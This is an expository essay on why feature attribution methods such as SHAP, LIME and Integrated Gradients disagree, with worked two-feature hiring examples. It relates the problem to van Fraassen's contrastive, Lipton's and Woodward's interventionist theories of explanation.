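# Contrastive and Interventionist Theories of Explanation and the Disagreement of Feature Attributions

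## What feature attributions compute and why they disagree

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single prediction of a machine learning model. A bank's model, for instance, might take a loan applicant's income, existing debts, and years in work and return a probability of default. A feature attribution method gives each of these input features a score meant to measure how much it contributed to that probability. Data scientists use such scores to debug models, and lenders and hospitals use them to justify decisions to the people affected.

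Many such methods exist, and they often give different scores for the same prediction of the same model. How to interpret this disagreement is partly a philosophical question. According to the contrastive theory of explanation, every explanation answers a question of the form "why P rather than Q". An explanation in the interventionist theory has to describe what would have happened if something had been changed. Two conflicting lists of scores might then be correct answers to different questions, or one of them might be wrong. To tell which, we need to know what the scores are, and a model with two features is enough to show most of this.

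### Scores that sum to a difference

Write the model as a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features and returns a number $f(x)$. An attribution is a vector of scores $(\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$. Most of the well-known methods aim at *additivity*:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_0$ is a reference output, either the model's output for some other input or its average output over many inputs. The scores therefore sum to the prediction minus the reference output. If the average predicted risk across applicants is 0.14 and this applicant's is 0.28, the scores sum to 0.14. The input, or distribution of inputs, used to compute $\phi_0$ is called the *reference*, and a single reference input is also called a *baseline*.

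Additivity fixes only the total. With two features, any pair of scores with the right sum will do, so a method needs a rule for dividing. The most popular rule comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how a group of players should split what they earn together, and laid down four conditions. The shares must add up to the whole; players who always add the same amount get the same share; a player who never adds anything gets nothing; and the shares in a combination of games are the same combination of the shares in each. Exactly one rule meets all four:

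$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all players, $S$ runs over the groups that do not include player $i$, and $v(S)$ is what group $S$ earns by itself. The bracket is what $i$ adds by joining $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$ when the players turn up in random order. So a Shapley value is what a player adds on arrival, averaged over all orders of arrival. With two players there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

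$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(1) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(1,2) - v(2)\bigr].$$

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularized the rule in machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. Features replace the players, and the prediction replaces the earnings.

### What the model outputs when a feature is absent

The substitution has a gap in it. The formula needs $v(S)$ for every group of features, but $f$ accepts only complete inputs. A hiring model that expects a candidate's sex and lifting ability has no output for a candidate whose sex is blank. Every Shapley-based method therefore has to add a *value function*, a rule for what counts as the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known or present. Three rules matter most:

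- The *marginal* value function keeps the present features at their actual values, draws the absent ones from the data without regard to the present ones, and averages the outputs: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$, where $\bar S$ is the set of absent features.
- The *conditional* value function draws the absent features only from cases that share the present values, so correlations survive: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.
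- The *causal* value function gives the absent features the values they would have if someone set the present ones by intervention in the world: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$. The *do* is Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable as opposed to observing it.

Some papers call the marginal rule "interventional", so it is easily confused with the causal rule. The marginal rule sets the model's inputs directly, while the causal rule sets variables in the world, whose effects then reach the model. The marginal rule also works with references other than the data, such as one fixed baseline or a uniform distribution over all possible inputs.

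The marginal and conditional rules agree in general only if the features are statistically independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and real features rarely are. Practitioners have not settled on either rule. In February 2026, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) called the conditional version standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) called the marginal version dominant in recent work and in the most used software. TreeSHAP, a fast implementation for models built from decision trees, offers both the marginal version and one that follows the splits of the trees, and its recent releases default to the marginal version, according to Gnasso (2026) in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*. Readers therefore cannot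 tell from the label "SHAP value" on a chart which quantity it shows.

### Two hiring models, worked by hand

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows the consequences with the example of a moving company that screens job applicants. Each applicant has two yes-or-no features, "is male" and "is a good lifter". Of the applicants, 10% are neither, 40% are male but not good lifters, and 50% are both. So 90% are male, 50% are good lifters, and every good lifter is male. The decision to explain is the one about a male good lifter, written (1,1).

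The first model recommends every man and nobody else, and it outputs 1 for this applicant. Lifting is an *irrelevant feature* for this model, meaning that changing it alone never changes the output. It is also a *proxy*, an irrelevant feature that correlates with one the model uses.

With neither feature known, the average output is 0.9, since 90% of applicants are male. Once "male" is known, the output is 1, whether or not lifting is also known. Only the value with lifting alone known depends on the choice between the conditional and the marginal rule.

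Under the conditional rule, look at the good lifters. All of them are male, so the model outputs 1 for all of them, and the value is 1:

- male: ½(1 − 0.9) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.05
- lifter: ½(1 − 0.9) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.05

Under the marginal rule, keep "good lifter" fixed and draw sex from the whole pool. The model ignores lifting, so the average output stays at 0.9:

- male: ½(1 − 0.9) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.10
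- lifter: ½(0.9 − 0.9) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

Now replace the data with a uniform reference, in which all four combinations are equally likely. Half of these imaginary applicants are male, so the value is 0.5 with nothing known and 0.5 with only lifting known:

- male: ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.50
- lifter: ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

All three sets of scores are additive. The conditional and marginal scores each sum to 0.10, which is 1 − 0.9, and the uniform scores sum to 0.50, which is 1 − 0.5. The model relies on sex to the same extent in all three cases, but the score for "male" is five times larger under the uniform rule than under the marginal rule because the difference being divided is larger.

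The other model recommends only men who are good lifters. It also outputs 1 for this applicant, but now every rule gives some credit to both features.

| Value function | Nothing known | Male known | Lifter known | Both known | Score: male | Score: lifter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.556 | 1 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Uniform reference | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

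The 0.556 is the share of men who are good lifters, five in nine. The conditional score for lifting is ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.556) = 0.472, and the same method gives the other scores.

This model treats its two features identically, and the applicant has both, yet the marginal rule gives lifting nine times the score of sex. Nearly everyone in the applicant pool is male, so being a good lifter is a bigger departure from the average than being male. Shapley's symmetry condition still holds, because it applies to the game $v$, which is not symmetric even though $f$ is. The conditional rule also satisfies Shapley's conditions when it gives lifting 0.05 in the model that uses only sex, because lifting adds something to $v$ while adding nothing to $f$. Shapley's uniqueness theorem therefore applies to each method, but their results differ. Merrick and Taly regard a nonzero score for an irrelevant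 feature as a defect; defenders of the conditional rule disagree.

Merrick and Taly do not compute a causal version, but we can compute one from the numbers if we add a causal assumption. Suppose that sex influences lifting ability, that lifting ability does not influence sex, and that nothing influences both. Training an applicant to lift well then does not change the applicant's sex. For the men-only model, the causal scores equal the marginal ones, 0.10 and 0. For the model that requires both features, the value is 0.556 with sex set and 0.9 with lifting set, which gives scores of 0.078 and 0.422. These match none of the rows in the table. A different causal assumption would give different scores, and we cannot tell from the model or the table of probabilities which assumption is right.

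### Methods outside the Shapley family

Three other methods come up constantly in comparisons. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many perturbed copies of the input and reports its coefficients. The plain gradient method reports the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which is how fast the output moves under a tiny nudge. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

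$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

The hiring model that requires both features is the product $x_1 x_2$ with inputs of 0 or 1. Sarpong and Commey use the same product, with real-valued inputs, as their running example. At (1,1) the plain gradient is 1 for each feature. These scores sum to 2 but the output is 1, so the plain gradient is not additive. Integrated Gradients gives ½ and ½ from the baseline (0,0). From the baseline (1,0) it gives 0 and 1, because the path changes only the second feature. The change of baseline alone explains the difference, since the example involves no randomness or correlation.

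### Three sources of disagreement

Two lists of scores can differ because of *estimation error*. The Shapley formula runs over $2^d$ groups of features, and each group requires an average over data, so software usually estimates the scores from samples. Merrick and Taly explained one prediction of a bicycle-rental model using 100 sampled references, and got attributions of −10 rentals for the hour of day and 8 for whether it was a working day. The 95% confidence intervals ran from −36 to 15 and from −1 to 12, so the signs were uncertain. With the full test set, the intervals shrank to 0.0 to 5.1 and 0.6 to 2.0.

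In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran SHAP on the same neural network and inputs, drawing 100 new background cases each time. On a large credit dataset, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, the top feature stayed the same in about 96 to 97% of runs, so the problem varies a lot with the data. Replacing the background cases with a few cluster centres made the results far more consistent, but it also changed the reference, and the stable scores often moved away from those for the full data. Consistency between runs is therefore weak evidence that a program has estimated the quantity its user had in mind.

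More computing reduces estimation error but not the disagreement in the hiring example, where the methods compute *different quantities* and each value is exact. Besides the treatment of correlated features, *GRANITE* (2026) lists the treatment of interactions as a main reason why quantities differ. An interaction is a part of the output that belongs to two or more features jointly. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) compares SHAP with two older techniques, partial dependence and permutation importance, while holding the reference fixed. Its analysis applies to the model that requires both features. Under the marginal rule, knowing "male" alone moves the average output by 0 and knowing "lifter" alone moves it by 0.4. The full difference is 0.5, which leaves an interaction of 0.1.

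- Partial dependence leaves the interaction out: 0 and 0.4.
- SHAP splits it evenly: 0.05 and 0.45.
- Permutation importance, in its version for single predictions, credits all of it to both features: 0.10 and 0.50.

Laberge and colleagues prove that the three coincide when the model has no interactions, so this source of disagreement disappears if they also share a reference.

The last source of disagreement is a change of model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) found a SHAP rank correlation below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons between models with the same predictions. Those scores describe different functions, so they don't raise the puzzle of rival scores for one function.

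### How large the disagreement is

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name "disagreement problem". Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often met conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Nearly all of the 25 thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. They minded when methods gave different top features, or put them in a different order, or gave them different signs. Krishna and colleagues built measures from these complaints and applied six methods to models trained on tables, text and images.

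For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about the risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. For news texts, most pairs of methods agreed on the exact rank of fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. For images, LIME and a SHAP variant, which scored whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001. Sampling error can explain little of this disagreement, because the researchers raised the sample sizes until the scores settled or went well beyond the usual recommendations. On COMPAS, which has only seven features, they computed the Shapley values over every possible group of features.

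More recently, *A lightweight hybrid deep learning approach for fashion mnist classification* compared three methods on 200 small pictures of clothing. The average rank correlation was 0.63 between Integrated Gradients and LIME, 0.37 between Integrated Gradients and SHAP, and 0.22 between LIME and SHAP. Among the top tenth of pixels, however, Integrated Gradients overlapped more with SHAP (34%) than with LIME (about 28%). The choice of measure also matters for rankings averaged over many loan applicants. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME share eight of their top ten features for credit risk, but LIME's first feature is eleventh under SHAP.

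So no single number measures the size of the disagreement. Rank measures also exaggerate it when several features have nearly equal scores, because a tiny shift can reorder them. Hwang and colleagues saw top features change places while the overall distance between the score lists stayed small. But nearly equal scores don't explain cases where two methods give a feature opposite signs, or where one method gives a feature zero and the other gives it the same score as the only feature the model uses.

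Researchers disagree about what such gaps mean. Krishna and colleagues suggest that, as models grow more complex, the methods may miss the true explanation in different ways, so several of their explanations could be false at once. Laberge and colleagues expect disagreement because the techniques characterize models differently. Sarpong and Commey call the two Integrated Gradients results for the product model valid relative to their baselines. Suppose the applicant at the moving company asks why the men-only model recommended him. One program returns 0.05 and 0.05, another returns 0.10 and 0, and neither has made a computational error. Is at least one of those answers wrong?

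## Contrastive and interventionist theories of explanation

To judge whether either answer to the applicant is wrong, we need to know what he is asking and what would make an answer correct. Philosophers of science have worked on both questions for more than half a century, mostly using examples from medicine, history and physics.

### Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions

"Why did Adam eat the apple?" is an ambiguous question. It may ask why Adam ate it and not somebody else, why he ate the apple and not another fruit, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" explains why he didn't hand the apple back, but not why he passed over the other fruit. Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, built a theory of explanation on this observation, which he credits to unpublished work by Bengt Hansson. In van Fraassen's view an explanation is an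 answer to a why-question, and the words of the question seldom settle which question it is. The context has to supply the rest. A fully specified question has three parts:

- The *topic* $P_k$ is the fact that the questioner wants explained.
- The *contrast class* $X = \{P_1, \dots, P_k, \dots\}$ contains the topic and the alternatives to it. Each alternative is a *foil*, the Q in "why P rather than Q".
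- The *relevance relation* $R$ settles what sort of factor the questioner will accept as a reason.

The question is then the triple $\langle P_k, X, R \rangle$, and changing any part of it gives a different question.

A medical example shows how the contrast class affects what counts as an answer. Paresis is a disease that only some people with untreated syphilis develop. A mother asks why her eldest son, the mayor, has paresis when her other sons do not. The answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But suppose someone has just learned that all the members of the mayor's country club once caught syphilis and never had it treated, and then asks why the mayor has paresis. This question has no answer, because syphilis does not set him apart from the other members. The topic is still the mayor's paresis, but the foils are now the other club members instead of his brothers.

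Van Fraassen illustrates the relevance relation with an example adapted from Aristotle. A father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. Normally he wants an answer like "because we are expecting company", and it would be impudent for the son to reply that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. But if they are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit, he needs the reply about the switch.

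A direct answer has the form "$P_k$, in contrast to the rest of $X$, because $A$". It is true if the topic is true, every foil is false, $A$ is true, and $A$ stands in the relation $R$ to the topic and the contrast class. For van Fraassen, the word "because" means only that $A$ is the kind of reason the questioner requested. It adds no further claim about causes or about what would have happened otherwise.

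It follows that every why-question presupposes that its topic is true, that no foil is true, and that at least one relevant proposition is true. If Peter and Paul both have paresis, nobody can correctly answer why Peter rather than Paul has it, and the right response is to correct the questioner. Van Fraassen distinguishes whether these presuppositions are true from whether the question *arises*, which depends on what the people in the conversation accept. If they wrongly believe that Paul is healthy, the question arises for them even though it has no true answer.

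A true and relevant answer can still be a poor one. Van Fraassen evaluates an answer by how probable $A$ is, how strongly it favours the topic over the foils, and whether another answer makes it irrelevant. An answer can favour the topic without making it more probable. His numerical example has a thousand alternatives. Ten of them, including the topic, start with a probability of 0.099 each, and the other 990 share the remaining 0.01. After the answer, the topic has a probability of 0.090 and every foil has about 0.001. The topic is slightly less probable than before, but it was only as probable as nine of the foils and is now about 99 times as probable as any of them.

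To show how one answer can make another irrelevant, he gives the example of a university that admits women at a lower rate than men. Within each department the two rates are about equal, but women tend to apply to the departments that reject more people. If we look only at the overall rates, "Because she is a woman" seems to explain why Janet was not admitted. Once we know that she applied to the history department, her sex makes no further difference to the probability of her admission, so the department is the better answer.

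Van Fraassen was less confident in these standards of evaluation than in the rest of the theory, and he offered no formula for combining them. He also had to let context determine which background knowledge to use in computing the probabilities, because the topic is already certain given everything we know. He wrote that a factor must be scientifically relevant before context can select it, but his formal definition does not restrict $R$ in this way. Critics object that, without this restriction, any truth could explain any other.

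### The Difference Condition

Peter Lipton restricted the answers by requiring them to cite causes. When there is a famine in India, a peasant may blame the drought while a World Health Organization official blames the government for failing to build food reserves. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton suggests that they have different foils in mind. The drought explains why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, when the rains came. The lack of reserves explains why there is a famine in India rather than in other countries that also had a drought.

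The rule behind these verdicts is the *Difference Condition*. To explain why P rather than Q, we must name something that caused P and show that no corresponding event occurred in the history of not-Q. It is modeled on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an experimenter compares two cases that are alike except that the effect and one possible cause occur in only one of them.

Lipton argues for the Difference Condition by comparing it with David Lewis's proposal that the answer to "Why P rather than Q?" must be a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. Lewis explained that he went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash had invited him. His wish to be among friends does not explain the choice, because he had good friends at both places and the wish would equally have been a cause of going to Oxford. If Oxford had invited him too,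 the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it would be a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, but it would no longer explain the choice. The Difference Condition correctly rules it out, because the history of his not going to Oxford would then contain a corresponding event, the Oxford invitation.

Lipton concedes that the condition is too simple. He has no general definition of a "corresponding" event that would exclude irrelevant absences, such as Cambridge's failure to invite Lewis. The condition is also easy to apply only where there are two actual cases to compare. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second case in which to look for the missing event. And real cases usually differ in several causes at once, some of which work against each other.

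For the thermometer, Lipton suggests using a counterfactual, a claim about what would have been the case otherwise. In his view, someone who asks why Smith rather than Jones has paresis often wants to know how Smith's past would have differed if Smith had stayed healthy. That question is too vague on its own, since there are many ways of staying healthy. Naming Jones makes it more definite, because we can hold fixed the parts of Smith's past that resemble Jones's and ask what would have to change in the rest. This is also why a contrast helps with repairs. A complete list of the causes of a car's black smoke would include many causes of its normal running, and removing one of those might only stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally leaves them out.

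### Contrasts of property, object and time

The foils in these examples are not all of one kind. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber sort contrastive questions by what varies between the fact and the foil, and their later paper, Weber and Van Bouwel (2009), in *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts*, supplies examples of each kind:

- A *property contrast* compares the property an object has with another that it might have had. Why were 61% of Belgians of working age in work in 2006, rather than the 70% at which the European Union aimed?
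- An *object contrast* compares two objects. Why were only 61% in work in Belgium, when 74.3% were in the Netherlands?
- A *time contrast* compares one object at two times. Why did the French Revolution start in 1789 rather than in 1750?

Why someone asks for an explanation affects which foil they choose. Weber and Van Bouwel note that people who compare a fact with what they expected want to know which causal factor they overlooked, while people who compare it with an ideal want a remedy. In their fictitious example, two neighbouring cities have always had cholera epidemics at the same time, after heavy rain. One year only Miasma City has an outbreak, because Koch City has just built sewers. The rain is a cause of the outbreak, but it fell on both cities. The difference is due to the sewers, which Miasma City can also build. If a geological accident affecting the groundwater had made the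 difference, the explanation would have been just as correct but would not have helped Miasma City find a remedy.

Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, argues that "rather than" covers two different structures. Adam could not both eat the apple and throw it away, so whatever explains why he ate it rather than throwing it away also explains why he didn't throw it away. But Smith and Jones could both have had paresis. To explain why Smith rather than Jones has it, we have to explain both why Smith got it and why Jones did not, applying the same generalization about syphilis to each man. Gijsbers calls this a *contrast of parallels* and reserves the term "contrast class" for alternatives that exclude one another. Van Fraassen and Lipton do not make this distinction. Gijsbers has a good point, though, because an object contrast makes a claim about a second actual case, and that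 claim can be false even if everything in the explanation of the original case is true. The same holds for a time contrast between 1789 and 1750, since what happened in 1750 is also a fact that the explanation can get wrong.

A foil also determines what the explainer may assume. Lipton's preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out at all. Some philosophers hold that "why P rather than Q" simply combines "why P" with "why not Q". Gijsbers replies that someone answering the contrastive question may assume that Lipton saw one of the two plays, but someone answering the separate questions may not. If a person hates all plays but hates old ones more, that preference can explain why he chose *Jumpers* over *Candide*, but not why he went to the theatre.

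### Interventions and what-if questions

In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) summarizes James Woodward's interventionist theory as the view that explaining an outcome means at least giving information about its causes. One feature causes another if, in some background circumstances, a possible intervention on the first would change the second.

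An *intervention* is a change to one variable that affects the outcome only through that variable. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring one on, so the reading is not a cause of the storm. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, consider a gardener who waters a plant with a high-pressure hose. This is not a proper intervention on the amount of water because the jet also damages the plant, so the plant's final height is poor evidence of the water's effect. The standard example of a proper intervention is a randomized experiment. If a coin toss decides which patients receive a drug, their prior health does not affect who gets it, so a difference in recovery between the two groups is evidence that the drug had an effect, though it could also be due to chance. A causal claim can be true even if nobody carries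 out the intervention, because it concerns what would happen if somebody did.

An explanation in this theory has a definite form. It gives the values of some causal variables $C_1, \dots, C_n$, and a generalization $E = g(C_1, \dots, C_n)$ from which the outcome follows. Woodward's conditions for a minimal explanation are:

1. The statements about the causes and the outcome are true, or at least approximately true.
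2. The generalization gives the actual outcome for the actual values of the causes.
3. The generalization also gives a different outcome for some other values of the causes, and gives it correctly: that outcome, or something close to it, would have resulted if an intervention had set the causes to those values.

In an example from Hitchcock and Woodward, a plant's height depends on water and fertilizer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the height in centimetres is $2W + 5F$, where $W$ is litres of water and $F$ is scoops of fertilizer. The plant received 10 litres and 2 scoops, and it is 30 cm tall, as the formula requires. For 8 litres and the same fertilizer, the formula gives 26 cm. If the plant really would have reached about 26 cm with 8 litres, the formula and the amounts it actually received together explain its height. The formula is not a law of nature, since it may fail for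 other plants and would certainly fail for a thousand litres.

Condition 3 matters most. In an old example of Wesley Salmon's, John takes birth control pills, no man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and so John does not become pregnant. Both premises can be true, and the conclusion follows from them. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* points out, the outcome would be the same if John stopped taking the pills. The argument therefore fails to answer what Woodward calls a "what-if-things-had-been-different question", or *what-if question* for short. An explanation must cite something on which the outcome depends, in addition to being true and logically valid.

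### Invariance and depth

A generalization is *invariant* under an intervention if it still holds when the intervention takes place. Invariance comes in degrees. Hooke's law, $F = -kx$, gives the restoring force of a spring for a range of extensions but fails if the spring is stretched too far. Newton's law of gravitation holds for a far wider range of masses and distances, but fails where the effects of general relativity become important. Both can explain on Woodward's account, which requires invariance under some interventions, not all. Explanations in biology or economics therefore need not cite exceptionless laws, which those fields rarely have.

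Hitchcock and Woodward use invariance to define *explanatory depth*. Roughly, one explanation is deeper than another if its generalization lets us correctly answer more what-if questions about the object in question. This differs from the traditional idea that a better explanation covers more objects. For example, a generalization may hold for every plant in the world without letting us work out what would have happened to a particular plant if it had received less water.

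They distinguish several ways a generalization can gain depth. It can be more accurate over the same range, hold over a wider range, or be less sensitive to how someone brings about a change. The plant formula goes wrong if most of the water arrives on the last day of the growing season, but a formula with a separate variable for each week could allow for that. The most fundamental gain comes from turning a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law gives the time an object takes to fall from a given height near the surface of the Earth. Newton's laws also show how that time depends on the planet's mass and radius, so we can use them to calculate how long the fall would take on Mars.

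These gains can conflict. A theory of plant physiology may let us answer many more what-if questions than the simple formula does, but predict the height of a particular plant less accurately. So no single scale of depth can rank every pair of explanations.

One of their examples reveals a weakness in condition 3. Galileo's law for falling objects is $h = 4.9\,t^2$, with the height in metres and the time in seconds. Hitchcock and Woodward describe a way to spoil it, which for two chosen heights of 1 and 2 metres looks like this:

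$$h + (h-1)(h-2) = 4.9\,t^2$$

The added product is zero at 1 metre and at 2 metres, so the equation gives the correct times for those heights. It is wrong at every other height. For a fall from 10 metres, it gives 4.1 seconds instead of about 1.4. If an object actually fell from 1 metre, the spoiled law gives the correct time, and it also gives the correct, different time for an intervention that raises the object to 2 metres. It therefore technically satisfies condition 3. Hitchcock and Woodward nevertheless deny that it explains anything, and compare it to a broken watch that is right twice a day. They require the generalization to hold for all interventions within some neighbourhood of the actual values that would change the outcome. One correct what-if answer is therefore necessary but not sufficient, since it may be a coincidence.

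According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake raise another objection to the definition of depth. They argue that a description in finer physical detail will always answer more what-if questions, so explanations at the lowest level would always rank above those in terms of, say, beliefs or prices. That result would be unwelcome, since part of the theory's appeal is its fit with the higher-level sciences. The objection threatens the ranking of explanations more than the minimal conditions, which a high-level explanation can still meet.

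### Where the theories meet and where they differ

Both theories treat explanation as a comparison. In the plant example, "the water explains the height" is incomplete. That the plant received 10 litres rather than 8 explains why it is 30 cm tall rather than 26. It does not explain why the plant is 30 cm tall rather than 20, because with 8 litres it would have been 26 cm tall. The explanation for that contrast is that the plant received 10 litres rather than 5. In general, $C = c$ rather than $c'$ explains why $E = e$ rather than the foil $e'$ only if an intervention setting $C$ to $c'$ would have changed $E$ to $e'$.

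*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) proposes a reason for the fit. It starts from how people converse and adds little more than the idea that they use "why" and "because" to talk about what depends on what, usually how an effect depends on its cause. Several features that earlier theorists built into their definitions then follow from this starting point. If this is right, speakers can settle on a contrast without a special rule of explanation. They work out which dependence the questioner wants to know about, much as they work out what "it" or "there" refers to.

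The theories still serve different purposes, since van Fraassen's triple identifies the question and Woodward's conditions test the answer. Two cases show that neither can replace the other.

Suppose someone asks why there is a storm rather than calm weather, and is told that the barometer fell. The fall makes a storm much more likely than calm, so it favours the topic (the storm) over the foil (calm weather). Van Fraassen can still reject the answer if the questioner wants a cause, or rank it below the drop in air pressure, because once that drop is known, the reading does not affect the probability of a storm. But these replies depend on the relevance relation and on which other answers are available. For Woodward, the reading is not a causal explanation in any context, because moving the needle would not change the weather.

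The famine is the reverse case. Had the Indian government stocked enough food, there would have been no famine, so the lack of reserves passes the interventionist test. But it does not explain why there is a famine this year rather than in earlier years, if the government had no reserves then either. Contrastive theory rules out this answer because it requires a difference between this year and the earlier ones.

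Lipton's and Woodward's counterfactuals also run in opposite directions. Lipton starts from the absence of the effect and asks what would have been different earlier, while Woodward starts from a change in the cause and asks what would have been different later. Woodward's questions usually have more definite answers. For example, if no one had struck the match, it would not have lit, but if it had not lit, it is unclear whether someone would still have struck it.

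### Explanatory pluralism

If context helps to determine the question, one event can have several correct explanations. *Explanatory pluralism* is the view that events often do. Van Bouwel and Weber (2008), in *A pragmatist defense of non-relativistic explanatory pluralism in history and social science*, distinguish pluralism about questions, about the answers to a question, and about both. They defend pluralism about both but deny that "anything goes".

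Pluralism about questions is the easiest to accept. Van Fraassen borrows an example from Norwood Russell Hanson, in which four people explain a fatal car accident. The physician cites multiple haemorrhage, the barrister the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder a defect in the brakes, and the civic planner the tall shrubbery at the turning. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and claims that a clear view could have prevented the accident. The carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and claims the same for better brakes. Each varies what the other holds fixed, so we can't merge their answers into a single comparison. But both claims can be true and pass Woodward's test.

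Two answers to a single question can also be compatible. Weber and Van Bouwel ask why there were revolutions in Bourbon France, Manchu China and Romanov Russia. Theda Skocpol answers that all three states were under military and economic pressure from abroad, while Michael Taylor points to a strong sense of community among the peasants. Each claims to have found a necessary cause, and an outcome can have several. Each answer is therefore at most part of the explanation, and a historian can accept both. The answers would conflict only if Skocpol or Taylor claimed to have found the only necessary cause.

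Answers are *rivals* when they address the same question and cannot both be correct. In van Fraassen's story, a French nobleman, the Chevalier, has built a tower whose shadow spoils afternoon tea on the terrace. He tells a guest that he made it 175 feet high to honour Marie Antoinette, who would have been 175 years old when he built it in 1930. The housemaid says that this is untrue, and that the tower marks the spot where he killed a maid he had loved. She says he made it that high so that its shadow would cover, at every sunset, the terrace where he had first declared his love. The two accounts give incompatible motives for the same height, so no choice of foil makes them both true.

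Pluralists therefore still need standards for judging answers, even though they accept many kinds of question. Weber and Van Bouwel require every causal explanation to be *factually accurate*, meaning that the events it cites took place, and *causally accurate*, meaning that there is sufficient evidence for the causal connection it claims. If someone explains the collapse of a bridge by an earthquake, there must have been an earthquake, and there must be sufficient evidence that earthquakes of that strength bring down bridges of that type. Likewise, the carriage-builder in Hanson's example can legitimately ask about the brakes, but "a defect in the brakes" is a false answer if the brakes were sound.

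## The view that disagreeing attributions answer different questions

Hanson's carriage-builder and civic planner can both be right about one car accident because they are answering different questions about it. *Question-relative pluralism* holds that two lists of feature attribution scores for one prediction can likewise both be correct, as answers to different questions. If the view is right, an applicant who gets different scores from two programs should first find out what each program compared him with.

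*Explanation for Whom?* (2026) gives a reason to take the reader's question seriously, because a developer and a regulator may both read the same attribution plot carefully and still disagree about whether it explains anything. Researchers judge such plots by whether they are faithful to the model, stable, and sparse (limited to a few features). These properties concern the plot's relation to the model, so a plot can have all of them without answering its reader's question.

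Sarpong and Commey go further, and call the question of which method is correct "usually ill-posed". In their survey, every method rests on one or more of five choices, and each choice settles a question that the user may never have considered:

- *Value function*: what does it mean for a feature to be absent?
- *Reference*: what should we compare the input with?
- *Path*, in methods like Integrated Gradients: which route should we take from the reference to the input?
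- *Perturbation distribution*, in methods like LIME: which neighbouring inputs count as local?
- *Conservation rule*, in methods that work backwards through a neural network: what quantity should each layer pass on?

Sarpong and Commey hold that asking which of two explanations is correct amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That doesn't establish pluralism, because two people can prefer different axioms for the same question, and then one of them may be mistaken. *GRANITE* is stricter about when explanations answer different questions. It treats explanations of a single prediction and explanations of a model's overall behaviour as being about different things, but it counts two explanations of the same kind as disagreeing whenever they differ because of how they treat absent features or interactions. So a pluralist has to show that each choice changes the question, and there is a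 proof of this for the choice of reference.

### Shapley scores as averages of comparisons

Merrick and Taly begin with a single reference, $r$. Absent features take their values from $r$, so the value of a group of features $S$ is

$$v_{x,r}(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S}) - f(r)$$

When every feature comes from $x$, this equals $f(x) - f(r)$, and the Shapley scores divide exactly that difference among the features. They answer the question "why $f(x)$ rather than $f(r)$?".

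Most software uses many references. Merrick and Taly's Proposition 1 states that the scores against a distribution $D$ of references are the average of the scores against the single references drawn from it:

$$\phi(v_{x,D}) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\bigl[\phi(v_{x,R})\bigr]$$

The result holds because a Shapley score is a weighted sum of the values of groups of features, with weights that do not depend on the reference. The value of each group under $D$ is, by definition, the average of its values under the single references. Averaging these values and then applying Shapley's formula therefore gives the same score as applying the formula for each reference and then averaging the results.

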